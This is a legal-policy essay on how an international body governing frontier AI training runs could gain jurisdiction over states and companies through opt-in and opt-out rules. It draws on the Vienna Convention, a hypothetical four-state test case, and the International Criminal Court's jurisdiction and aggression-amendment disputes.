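# Opt-in and opt-out jurisdiction in international bodies governing frontier AI training

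## Whom an international AI body could bind, and how states consent

Developers build the most capable AI models ("frontier" models) in training runs, very large computations in which a model learns from data. Researchers have proposed, and some governments have begun to discuss, an international body that could license the largest runs in advance, inspect them while they go on, or stop them. States would create this body by treaty, and some states would stay outside it. Who would have to obey it depends on its jurisdiction, which here means its legal power to make rules for, inspect, judge or penalise a given state, company or person.

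No body with such powers exists as of December 2026. In September, 22 political leaders, none of them from the United States or China, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking UN members to consider founding an institution that would set standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and convene governments once AI reaches certain levels of capability. On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 economies, while President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

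### Training runs, compute thresholds and a test case

During training, software adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, found that most proposals for an AI treaty rely on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. More compute in training tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm, so the threshold works as a first filter for runs that need a closer look.

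In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the compute threshold for regulation ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as its line for models with "systemic risk". Some critics doubt that compute is a suitable measure at all, because its link to capability is an observed pattern and not a law of nature. Any threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. One proposal would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers would revise thresholds every couple of months.

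A training run also takes place in one or a few buildings, which an inspector could visit and a government could shut down while the run is under way. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, considers chips the most workable of AI's inputs to control because officials can count, track and withhold them, and few firms supply them. But the developer, the building, the chip maker and the customers may be in different countries. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports, in *ООН*, that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has argued that the states that host AI and the states in its supply chains must at least agree on common red lines.

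A simple test case puts each of these in a different country:

- A company incorporated in state A trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The data centre is in state B.
- The chips come from state C.
- The company sells access to the finished model in state D.

Suppose A, C and D are parties to an AI treaty, meaning they have accepted its obligations, and B is not a party. The treaty sets up a body and requires a licence from it for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company has not asked for one.

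### What a non-party owes

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent, so B need not require a licence, admit inspectors or halt the run, however many other states have joined. The chapter *Article 34* in a scholarly commentary on the Convention derives this rule from the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that the rule is not absolute.

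B could take on a duty without joining, but only if the parties meant to offer it that duty and B accepted expressly and in writing (Article 35). For example, B might accept a duty covering a single data centre in return for something it wants. Revoking or changing the duty would then require the consent of both B and the parties, unless they had agreed otherwise (Article 37).

The general law requires a non-party to take a positive step before it owes anything, but lets silence count as acceptance of a benefit. If the parties intend to give non-parties a right, such as access to the body's safety findings, the law presumes that a non-party assents until it indicates the contrary (Article 36). A non-party that uses such a right must also comply with its conditions, which gives the parties some leverage over states that will not join.

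Article 38 leaves open one route by which a treaty rule can bind states that never accepted it. The rule can become custom if states in general follow it and regard it as law. There is currently no general practice of licensing training runs that could develop into such a custom, so B faces little risk of being bound this way for now.

### Territory, nationality and effects

Private firms build nearly all of the most powerful models, so a treaty needs a way to govern them. Baker describes two. States that join can promise to regulate companies through their domestic law, or, less commonly, the treaty can place duties directly on corporations. Even with direct duties, enforcement would probably still fall mainly on states, so in practice it matters most which state may lawfully regulate the training run.

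The American Law Institute, an organisation of US lawyers and judges, set out the main grounds for jurisdiction in its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*. A state may make law for conduct that takes place wholly or substantially on its territory, for the activities of its nationals at home and abroad, and for conduct elsewhere that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect on its territory. Other lists differ slightly. For example, the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) lists five grounds and treats effects as part of the territorial ground.

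B has the strongest claim to jurisdiction because the training run takes place in its territory. It could adopt the treaty's rules as its own law at any time, but it has no duty to do so.

State A can rely on nationality to forbid its company from training above 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world without a licence. But a state's power to enforce rules is narrower than its power to make them, and A's inspectors cannot enter a data centre in state B without B's permission. A therefore has to act within its own borders, where it can fine the company, seize assets or prosecute executives. The company may also be able to avoid the rule by running the project through a subsidiary incorporated in B. Such a subsidiary is usually considered B's national, so A would have to regulate the parent's control of it instead, which B could more easily contest.

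C and D can both base jurisdiction on their territory, but the training happens in neither. C may block the export of the chips or attach conditions to it. Once the chips are running in B, C depends on those conditions and on the threat to withhold the next shipment. D may bar the sale of access to an unlicensed model, which hurts the company commercially but happens after the training run has finished.

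A state whose only link to a training run is fear of the result would have to base its jurisdiction on effects. This is the most disputed of these grounds, and I think it fits training badly.

A training run usually has no effect abroad while it is under way. Harm comes later, if someone misuses the model, steals it or loses control of it. The Third Restatement's wording covers intended effects, but developers don't intend these harms. The later Fourth Restatement, as reproduced on the open casebook site H2O, covers only conduct that "has a substantial effect". A government that wanted to stop a run in advance would be claiming jurisdiction over a predicted effect, which is a larger claim than jurisdiction over one that has already occurred. Lawyers also disagree about how far international law, as opposed to courtesy between states, requires restraint when such claims conflict.

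States increasingly regulate conduct abroad, partly because there are more multinational corporations, according to a 2006 text by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law (United Nations, *Extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2014). Still, a treaty between A, C and D cannot give the new body any power over B. It can commit the three states to use their existing powers together against the same training run. How firmly it commits them depends on the choices it leaves open.

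### Opt-in, opt-out and the five points of choice

An opt-in rule binds a state or company only after it takes a separate step to accept the rule. An opt-out rule binds it unless it takes a step to refuse, so a party that does nothing is bound. The International Law Commission (2000) gave examples of both in a commentary on treaty practice. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Human Rights Committee can hear other parties' complaints against a state only if that state has declared that it allows them, which it may do at any time. A 1957 European convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes applies arbitration to every party except those that excluded it when they ratified. A treaty can also make jurisdiction automatic, so that any state that joins is subject to it and cannot opt out.

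Either kind of rule can apply at five separate points, and a treaty may combine them in almost any way.

| Point of choice | Opt-in version for an AI body | Opt-out version for an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the treaty | A state has no duties until it joins | Not possible for duties: silence cannot bind a non-party |
| Accepting a particular duty | A party accepts inspections by a separate declaration | Inspections apply unless a party excludes them on joining |
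| Accepting a rule change | A lower compute threshold binds only the parties that accept it | The lower threshold binds parties that do not object by a set date |
| Accepting a particular case or inspection | Inspectors need the party's permission for each visit | The visit goes ahead unless the party objects in time |
| A company's own acceptance | A developer signs up for the body's audits | Audits cover every large developer that does not decline them |

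A state usually joins a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it, which means formally accepting its obligations. A state that has only signed must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join (Article 18 of the Vienna Convention). A treaty does not normally apply to events that ended before a state joined, so if B ratified a month after the run ended, the licensing rule would not cover that run. How many states should join at the start is contested. Baker notes that a small group could agree much faster, since few countries host frontier development. But Baker also notes that harm from AI would affect other countries too, and that states with no voice in the rules might see little reason to join later.

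A state that joins a treaty accepts all of it by default. It can accept just part of the treaty only if the treaty permits this or the other parties agree (Article 17).

The default may cause an AI body the most trouble when its rules change. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind an existing party that does not accept it. Suppose the parties lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and A refuses. A keeps the old threshold, C and D apply the new one, and a state that joins afterwards normally applies the new one with C and D and the old one with A. After a few yearly revisions, members could be applying several thresholds at once. The drafters can avoid this by writing a different procedure into the treaty, such as tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough members object.

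A party may also accept inspections in general but keep a veto over each one. The time limit for answering a request then matters, because a government with 30 days to reply could let a 29-day training run finish first.

Companies are not parties to treaties, so a company's acceptance is only a promise unless a contract, a licence or national law gives it legal effect. Developers have made such promises, including in Paris on November 9, as Teige reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). A company's consent does not replace a state's, so if the developer in the test case invited the body's inspectors to the data centre, B could still refuse them entry.

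### Reservations and withdrawal

States can also escape a duty through a reservation or by withdrawing, and neither is quite the same as opting out.

A reservation is a statement, made on joining a treaty, that excludes or changes one of the treaty's provisions for that state. A state can make one even if no clause in the treaty provides for it. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and other parties may object. An AI treaty of this kind would found an international organisation, so a reservation would also need the acceptance of the organisation's competent organ, unless the treaty provides otherwise (Article 20). Under that default rule, a state could not join the body and exempt its own largest developer without the organ's acceptance.

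Parties to a treaty negotiate an opt-out clause in advance and normally have no right to object when a state uses it. Lawyers have argued over whether a statement made under such a clause is a reservation. The International Labour Organization accepts no reservations to its conventions but lets states exclude listed parts of some of them, and it has long held that these exclusions are not reservations. The International Law Commission found this reasoning "somewhat less than convincing". Its final guide, the *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (Centre for International Law, 2011), classes an opt-out made on joining a treaty as a reservation the treaty expressly authorises. Opt-in declarations fall outside the guide because they add to a state's duties.

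After joining, a state may make a new reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other party objects. Some treaties let a party drop particular provisions later, which the International Law Commission regards as partial withdrawal. One labour convention, for example, lets a state give up chosen parts ten years after the convention enters into force. Without such a clause, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty (Article 44), so if A came to dislike inspections, it would have to accept them or leave. If A could drop inspections at a week's notice, it would be most tempted to do so when its company was planning a training run that could not pass one, so the length of notice may matter as much as the right to opt out.

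## The International Criminal Court: joining means accepting jurisdiction

The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. States that join its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, have almost no choice about which parts to accept. Under Article 12(1), a state that becomes a party thereby accepts the Court's jurisdiction over the first three crimes, and Article 120 prohibits reservations. Aggression has separate and much looser rules. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not among the treaty's 125 parties.

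Under Article 12(2), the Court can hear a case only if the crime took place on a party's territory or the accused is a party's national. It can therefore try a party's soldier for a war crime in a country that never joined, and a non-party's soldier for a war crime in a country that did. Neither the victims' nationality nor the suspect's presence in a party's territory gives the Court jurisdiction.

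A non-party can also accept jurisdiction by declaration (Article 12(3)). Ukraine did so in 2014, as The Week's *America's war on the ICC* notes, and became a party only in January 2025. US officials worried that a state could use such a declaration to expose an enemy's soldiers to prosecution over a single incident while shielding its own. In response, negotiators added a rule in 2000 that a declaration covers all the relevant crimes in the whole situation. An AI treaty that allowed one-off acceptance would need a similar rule to stop a government from inviting inspectors into a foreign company's data centre while keeping them out of a domestic rival's.

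The UN Security Council can refer any situation to the Court under Article 13(b), even one with no link to a state party. It referred Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, could each veto a similar referral of a training run.

### The proposals that failed in Rome

The International Law Commission's 1994 draft would have made jurisdiction automatic only for genocide. After joining, a state would have declared which of the other crimes it accepted jurisdiction over, and for how long. The Commission took this opt-in system from the rules of the World Court, and had also considered an opt-out version in 1993. Kaul, who spoke for Germany at the Rome conference and wanted a strong court, writes in *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction* that critics expected a patchwork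 of declarations that would leave the ICC ineffective. In Rome, 27 states still supported some form of opting in or out, though some wanted it only for war crimes.

Governments also disagreed about which states would have to accept the Court's jurisdiction in a given case. The last two columns below show what each proposal would have meant if the non-party gave no special consent and the Security Council did not act.

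| Proposal | Whose acceptance the Court would need | Crime by a party's national in a non-party | Crime by a non-party's national in a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Law Commission, 1994 (except genocide) | The state where the crime took place and the state holding the suspect, by separate declarations | No | Only if both states had opted in |
| France, 1996 | Every affected state, in each case | No | No |
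| United Kingdom, 1998 (revised) | The state where the crime took place | No | Yes |
| United States, 1998 (except genocide) | The state where the crime took place and the accused's home state | No | No |
| South Korea, 1998 | Any one of four: the state where the crime took place, the state holding the suspect, the accused's home state or the victim's | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, 1998 | No particular state | Yes | Yes |
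| Article 12, as adopted | The state where the crime took place or the accused's home state | Yes | Yes |

The Korean proposal had the most support, with 85% of the delegations that spoke in the July 14 debate favouring it. It would have gone further than Article 12 by letting a party that caught a suspect give the Court jurisdiction even if neither the suspect's country nor the country of the crime had joined. Kaul considers the loss of this basis for jurisdiction the most serious defect of the final text.

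The five permanent members of the Security Council proposed a different package, with a ten-year, extendable opt-out for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Japan had already suggested something similar. States that wanted a strong court refused, because a government could have renewed its exemption indefinitely and been a member while avoiding most of the duties. Germany countered with a single three-year opt-out for war crimes only. On the last night, the conference's organising bureau settled on a single seven-year opt-out for war crimes (Article 124), largely to win over France. The United States made a final proposal to require the consent of non-parties, but the conference voted 113 to 17, with 25 abstentions, not to consider it.

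Only France and Colombia used Article 124. France gave up its exemption in 2008, about a year early. Colombia kept its exemption for the full seven years, during a civil war, so the Court has no jurisdiction over war crimes there before November 2009. In 2015 the parties voted to delete the article, but the deletion takes effect only after seven-eighths of them ratify it, and too few have done so. A seven-year exemption would be much more damaging in an AI treaty, because the compute threshold could change many times in that period.

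### Nationals of states that never joined

The US delegation objected in Rome that a treaty cannot subject a state's citizens to a court the state has not accepted. It relied on Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates no duties for a non-party, and called such jurisdiction "quite unorthodox in treaty practice". It also argued that US forces abroad needed protection from politically motivated charges.

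Kaul replies that the non-party acquires no duty, so it does not have to arrest anyone or send evidence, whoever is on trial. The accused person's duties come from international criminal law, which already forbids genocide and war crimes. And a country can normally try a foreigner for a crime on its soil without asking the foreigner's government.

Under the delegation theory, a state that can try the foreigner itself can hand that power to a court it sets up with others. This explains why Article 12 relies on territory and nationality, the two least disputed grounds of criminal jurisdiction. But the theory may also limit the Court, because a state cannot hand over power it does not have. Israel has argued, for example, that Palestine cannot give the Court jurisdiction over Israelis because the Oslo Accords denied Palestine that jurisdiction. Some lawyers similarly argue that foreign heads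 of state, who are immune in national courts, must also be immune before the Court.

Two rival theories would avoid these limits. Germany's proposal rested on universal jurisdiction, the principle that any state may prosecute the gravest crimes wherever they happen, so states could also do so together. The law professor Sadat (2023), in *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, argues that states create international courts to do things national courts cannot, such as hearing disputes between governments. They don't transfer their own powers to these courts. On this view, the Court's powers come from its treaty and from general international law, and the test is whether international law prohibits what the treaty provides. Sadat advised the Court's prosecutor for ten years, so this is partly an insider's defence.

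Delegation is the theory that matters most for an AI body, because it requires only that the parties already have lawful power over the conduct. Universal jurisdiction wouldn't help, because no rule of customary law makes unlicensed training an international crime. Sadat's theory also seems a poor fit, since it requires, among other things, a crime under international law. In the test case, A, C and D could delegate their existing powers to a new body, but they couldn't delegate power over B's territory because they don't have it.

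### Crimes that cross a border

The Court has had to decide how much of a crime must happen in a party's territory for it to have jurisdiction. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Bangladesh is a party and Myanmar is not. The prosecutor asked the judges whether the Court could take up the deportations, and on September 6, 2018 a pre-trial chamber ruled that it could.

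The chamber reasoned that forcible transfer can take place within one country, but deportation is complete only when the victims cross a border, and these victims crossed into Bangladesh. It held that the Court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of it, takes place on a party's territory. In 2019 another chamber approved a full investigation on much the same basis. In 2024 the prosecutor applied for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing, Myanmar's military ruler (Justice in Conflict, *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction*, 2026).

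The ruling does not extend the Court's jurisdiction to killings that took place entirely inside Myanmar. That did not change in November 2026, when the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide.

Training could also be spread over several countries, and the same reasoning would then give an AI body broad jurisdiction. Suppose the company runs 5% of the computation in a second data centre, in state C. That share is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the treaty's threshold of 10²⁵, but it would still bring the whole run under the treaty if the treaty prohibits the run as a whole and doesn't count each site separately.

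If all the computation takes place in B, the answer depends on what else the treaty prohibits. Engineers who start and steer the run from an office in A are arguably carrying out part of it there. The drafters could also prohibit "training a model without a licence and selling access to it", so that the sale in D is one element of the violation. But then no violation would occur until the sale, after the training is over. A broader ban on preparing, directing or carrying out an unlicensed run would apply to the office in A much earlier.

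The ruling gives less support to a state that merely fears harm from the finished model. In the Myanmar case, an element of the crime took place in Bangladesh, and neither chamber relied on harmful effects alone.

### Non-surrender agreements, sanctions and withdrawals

A non-party can make the Court's jurisdiction hard to use even if that jurisdiction is legally valid. From 2002 the United States asked governments to promise never to hand over Americans to the Court, and about 100 signed, including many parties to the Rome Statute. The US relied on Article 98 of the Statute, which bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would force a state to break certain agreements with another state. Whether Article 98 covers agreements this broad is disputed. In 2003 the US suspended military aid to about 35 countries that had not signed, though it later dropped most of these penalties.

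Sanctions have been a larger threat. The first Trump administration sanctioned Court officials over an investigation of US personnel in Afghanistan, and the second sanctioned more after the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a former defence minister. On October 9, 2026 it sanctioned the Court as a whole. US licences allow many routine dealings with the Court until April 7, 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). In the meantime, Washington wants the Court's members to negotiate. According to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, it wants the Court's powers to cover only nationals of member states. The Court could then no longer try other nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

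The sanctions have effects far beyond US territory. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that banks in other countries may also refuse to deal with the Court, because they could lose access to the US banking system. The Court has had to replace US software and has lost a French insurer that does business in the United States. Challenges in US courts have had mixed results. Russak-Hoffman's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge held that the president had the authority to issue the underlying order, but that the US constitution protects people who want to submit evidence to the Court.

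Formally narrowing the Court's jurisdiction would be slow. Two-thirds of the parties must approve an amendment to Article 12, and seven-eighths (110 of 125) must then ratify it. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) gives December 2027 as the earliest likely date for a vote. Diplomats told Reuters there was no concrete plan for an amendment and that members were unlikely to accept blanket immunity for non-parties' nationals. But some were discussing an exemption for troops on international missions, and some thought members could "clarify" the Court's power over sitting heads of state.

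Seven parties have begun to leave the Court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which call it a tool of neocolonial repression, gave formal notice in June 2026 (Zambian Observer, *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have formally begun the process of withdrawing*). Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan followed after the US began a campaign in July to dismantle what it calls the threat from the Court. The link to US pressure is clearest for Chad, whose foreign minister said a US official had asked it to reconsider its membership (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*). Tajikistan had another motive, because the Court had criticised it in March for failing to arrest Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, during a visit. A withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, and duties from the period of membership survive it (Israel National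 News, 2026, *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave*). The Philippines left in 2019, but its former president Rodrigo Duterte went on trial in The Hague on November 30, 2026 over killings that took place while it was a party.

Seven departures out of 125 is a small share, and the Court has lost no large funder. The sanctions seem more dangerous to the Court than the withdrawals. An AI body might be even more vulnerable to sanctions, because it would need advanced chips and cloud computing to test models, and few firms supply these. If state B were home to some of those firms, it could cut off the body's supply without disputing the treaty's legality.

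### Complementarity, cooperation and companies

Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, argues that people designing an AI treaty should study the ICC closely. Most proposals draw on arms control, where the weapons belong to governments rather than companies. Pearce considers the Court the leading example of a multilateral body that enforces international duties on parties other than states. Pearce worries in particular that a company could train a model unlawfully in one country and profit from it in another, and doubts that each national regulator can check what a company does in other countries.

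Pearce would first borrow complementarity. Article 1 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021) makes the Court complementary to national criminal jurisdictions. Under Article 17, it may take a case only if no state with jurisdiction is genuinely dealing with it, or if the state doing so is unwilling or unable to act properly. An AI body could work the same way, leaving A's regulator to deal with the company and stepping in only if the regulator did nothing or ran a sham inquiry. Governments might accept such a body more easily, and it would need fewer staff.

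However, complementarity is slow. When the prosecutor opens an investigation, states normally have one month to reply that they are investigating the matter themselves (Article 18). If a state does so and asks for deferral, the prosecutor usually has to defer, and can review that decision after six months. The training run in the test case takes 29 days, so it could finish before the reply period ends. Non-parties can also ask for deferral, so B could announce its own inquiry and ask the prosecutor to defer to it. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by letting the body order a pause first and decide afterwards which regulator should take the case.

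Pearce would also borrow the duty to cooperate in Part 9 of the Statute, under which parties must arrest suspects, hand over evidence and trace assets when the Court asks. This suits AI, since a company's data centre, staff and money may all be in different countries. But the duty doesn't bind non-parties, the Court has no police, and Tajikistan's failure to arrest Putin shows how weak the duty can be when a powerful neighbour is involved.

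The most obvious mismatch, which Pearce acknowledges, is that the Court tries only human beings (Article 25). France proposed in Rome to include companies as well. Its final version would have let the Court convict a private corporation only after convicting a person who controlled it and had acted on its behalf. France had to withdraw even this narrow proposal. Many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law. Under complementarity, the Court might have had to treat those countries as unable to prosecute, and so take over cases that other countries could have kept. Delegates also had only five weeks for the entire treaty and ran out of time to settle how a company would stand trial.

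Neither problem needs to stop an AI treaty, which could rely on fines and licences instead of criminal convictions. Most countries already fine and license companies. Pearce points to the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million for prohibited AI systems. There is also a small precedent in an international criminal court. In 2016 the UN-backed Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000.

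### The test case under the Court's rules

If the AI treaty copied Article 12 and extended it to companies, the body would have jurisdiction over the company in the test case because A is a party, even though B, where the training takes place, is not. A could not opt out or veto the case, whereas under the general law it could have chosen not to act against its company.

If the treaty covered only individuals, the body would have to look at each person's nationality. It could pursue an executive who is a citizen of A, but not a citizen of B who ran the data centre and never acted outside B. But covering individuals would make it harder to escape jurisdiction through a subsidiary. If the company moved the project to a firm incorporated in B, the body would still have jurisdiction over the executives from A who directed it.

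In either version, B has no duty to help. Article 4 of the Rome Statute allows the Court to operate on a non-party's territory only by special agreement, so inspectors would still need B's permission under the same rule. The body would have to rely on the parties' own powers over the company's assets, chips and sales, though D could now also arrest an executive who travelled there. These measures might persuade the company to stop, but only if they came within the 29 days. The Court has been slow, with 34 cases and 15 convictions since its first case in 2006.

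The rule on withdrawal would work better. If A gave notice on the day the run began, it would remain a party for another year, and the body would keep its jurisdiction over that run even after A left. The company could avoid that jurisdiction only by waiting to start training until A's withdrawal took effect.

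## The crime of aggression: members may opt out and outsiders are exempt

The crime of aggression is roughly a leader's decision to wage an illegal war. Parties to the Rome Statute can opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over it by sending the Court a declaration. Nationals of non-parties are exempt without a declaration, even if their country attacks a party, unless the UN Security Council refers the case. The United States now wants a similar exemption for the other crimes the Court can try.

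### Why aggression was unfinished in 1998

The Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals convicted German and Japanese leaders of waging aggressive war. Many governments wanted the new Court to have the same power, but in Rome they could not agree on a definition of the crime. The UN General Assembly had adopted a definition of aggression in 1974, but it was ambiguous and did not define the "war of aggression" for which a court could punish individuals. In *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression*, Kreß (2018), a Cologne law professor who advised the German delegations from the Rome conference onwards, explains that aggression was listed as a crime in Article 5 only through a last-minute compromise, which grew out of a proposal by the Non-Aligned Movement.

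Article 5(2) barred the Court from acting on the crime of aggression until the parties had adopted a provision that defined the crime and set the conditions for jurisdiction.

Liechtenstein's diplomats led much of the work that followed, and by 2009 a working group had agreed on a definition. It covers acts such as invasion, bombardment or blockade, but only if they are a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter, which excludes small incidents and cases where the law is seriously in doubt. It applies only to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, so a defendant would nearly always be a president, a minister or a general. This probably explains why some governments that had accepted automatic jurisdiction over war crimes wanted a choice about aggression.

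Jurisdiction was harder to settle than the definition. A paper by Liechtenstein in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the facilitation on the activation of the jurisdiction* (2017) describes the split. About half of the delegations wanted an opt-in rule for parties and a complete exemption for non-parties. The other half wanted the same jurisdiction as for the other three crimes, so that an attack on a party would be enough to give the court jurisdiction. The two sides compromised in June 2010 at a review conference in Kampala, Uganda.

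### Article 15 bis and the Security Council route

*The crime of aggression* (Review Conference of the Rome Statute, 2010) added two articles on jurisdiction. Article 15 bis applies when a state refers a case or the prosecutor opens one, and Article 15 ter applies when the Security Council refers one.

Under paragraph 4 of Article 15 bis, the Court may try a crime of aggression that arises from an act by a party, unless that party has "previously declared" that it does not accept this jurisdiction. The party files the declaration with the Court's registrar. The text does not require it to give reasons and sets no notice period. Within three years, the party must consider withdrawing the declaration, but it may keep it.

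An opt-out declaration covers only attacks by the state that makes it. A state could therefore ratify the amendments, opt out, and still have the Court try foreign leaders who attacked it. Several governments gave this as a reason a ratifying state might find the opt-out useful.

Under paragraph 5, the Court cannot try a non-party's nationals for aggression or act when the crime takes place on a non-party's territory. Staying out therefore shields a state's leaders from prosecution by the Court for aggression, but it also leaves the state without the Court's protection if someone invades it, which gives a weak state some reason to join.

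Even when the Court has jurisdiction, the prosecutor cannot start an investigation without first checking whether the Security Council has found that an act of aggression took place. If it has not, the prosecutor must notify the UN Secretary-General, wait six months, and then get permission from the pre-trial judges. The Council can also suspend the case.

Neither the opt-out nor the exemption applies if the Security Council refers the case. The parties recorded an understanding in Kampala that the Court may then act whether or not the state concerned has accepted its jurisdiction. But each of the five permanent members can veto a referral. ECCHR (2025), a human rights organisation that supports reform, says political deadlock often makes this route ineffective. In practice the exemption is therefore most secure for China, Russia and the United States, which are non-parties with a veto, and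 for any non-party that one of the five protects.

Under the Kampala text, the Court could exercise jurisdiction only after 30 ratifications and a further decision by the parties, to be taken after January 1, 2017.

### The dispute over Article 121(5)

Almost as soon as the conference ended, governments disagreed about whether the Court could try a state party's leaders for invading another party if the victim had ratified the Kampala amendments and the attacker had neither ratified them nor opted out.

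The answer depends on Article 121(5), the Rome Statute's rule for amending Articles 5 to 8, which list and define the crimes. Its first sentence brings such an amendment into force only for the parties that accept it, one year after each accepts. Its second sentence bars the Court from exercising jurisdiction over a crime covered by the amendment when a non-accepting party's nationals commit it or when it takes place on that party's territory.

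On the opt-out reading, the Court can try the leaders:

1. Every state accepted jurisdiction over the crimes in Article 5 when it joined (Article 12(1)), and aggression was on that list from the start.
2. Article 5(2) told the parties to set conditions for this one crime. These special conditions prevail over the general rule for amendments.
3. The condition they set is paragraph 4 of Article 15 bis. It refers to an act by a party, whether or not that party has ratified, and it covers every party that has not opted out.
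4. The invaded state's ratification is therefore enough.

On the opt-in reading, it cannot:

1. The Kampala text amends the list and definitions of crimes, and the parties resolved that it would enter into force under Article 121(5).
2. The second sentence of Article 121(5) excludes the nationals and territory of parties that have not accepted an amendment.
3. The conference did not set this sentence aside, and states cannot apply half of a paragraph and ignore the rest.
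4. A party that has not ratified is therefore outside the Court's jurisdiction without doing anything. The opt-out is an extra choice for parties that have ratified.

The two sides disagree first about what a state accepted by joining. Supporters of the opt-in reading argue that nobody could have consented in 1998 to a crime that had no definition. They also cite Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, under which an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. The other side replies, as Kaul does to the US objection, that the attacking state acquires no new duty when the Court tries its nationals for a crime on the victim's territory. This seems a good answer to the Vienna Convention argument, but it is much weaker against Article 121(5), whose second sentence restricts the Court's exercise of jurisdiction whether or not the state has any duty.

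Article 5(2) is the best ground for setting aside the second sentence of Article 121(5), but its wording doesn't clearly support either side. It requires a provision "adopted in accordance with articles 121 and 123". France, the UK and their allies took this to mean that Article 121 applies in full. But Article 121 treats the adoption of an amendment, which needs consensus or a two-thirds vote, separately from its entry into force, so the phrase could refer only to adoption. Liechtenstein also noted that the parties had already departed from the second sentence when they agreed that Security Council referrals need no state's consent.

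The opt-out reading better explains why the opt-out exists. The Kampala resolution lets a party opt out before it ratifies, which would seem pointless if parties that had not ratified were already exempt. A possible answer is that an early declaration would protect a state from the moment its ratification took effect. Another objection to the opt-in reading is that it lets an aggressor state shield its leaders in two ways, by declining to ratify or by ratifying and then opting out. Liechtenstein and Switzerland maintained that no delegation in Kampala had asked for this double protection.

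The negotiating history is less conclusive than either side suggests. Until almost the end of the conference, the draft contained two rival statements about whether the second sentence applied. The negotiators deleted both when they introduced the opt-out. Liechtenstein takes this as proof that the opt-out had settled the question, but delegates might also have deleted them because they had decided to leave it open. Several governments later said they had left the conference with a different understanding of the deal.

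Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom set out the opt-in reading in a joint paper in March 2017. Australia, Denmark and Poland took the same view. Liechtenstein answered with its own paper, followed by Argentina, Botswana, Samoa, Slovenia and Switzerland. Kreß finds Canada's position surprising because Canada had helped broker the Kampala compromise. According to the campaign site crimeofaggression.info (2026), most states and experts who have expressed a view favour the opt-out reading, though many states have expressed none.

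The treaty text supports the opt-in reading more clearly, although the opt-out reading better explains the bargain behind it. An AI treaty could easily produce the same dispute if it let states opt out of a rule without specifying whether the rule covers parties that never accepted it.

### What the parties decided in 2017

The parties met in New York in December 2017 to decide whether to activate the jurisdiction. Without consensus, they needed a two-thirds majority, then 82 votes. More than 30 delegations backed a Swiss proposal to activate it and leave the dispute to the judges. France and the UK refused because the judges might choose the opt-out reading.

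Other delegations offered the states that favored the opt-in reading ways to protect their leaders whatever the judges decided. Kreß and Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor who disagreed with Kreß about the law, drafted one. A state would write to the Court that it considered the opt-in reading correct, and the letter would count as an opt-out if the judges ruled otherwise. Brazil, Portugal and New Zealand proposed a list that any party could join, and the Court would not exercise jurisdiction over aggression committed by the listed states' nationals or on their territory.

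France and the UK rejected these too. They argued that a state would lose face if it had to opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, according to *ASP Plenary Meetings* (Bones and Ernst, 2018), an account of the final session. Some governments also thought an opt-out might need their parliament's approval. The default mattered a great deal to these states, even though a state could have opted out by sending one letter.

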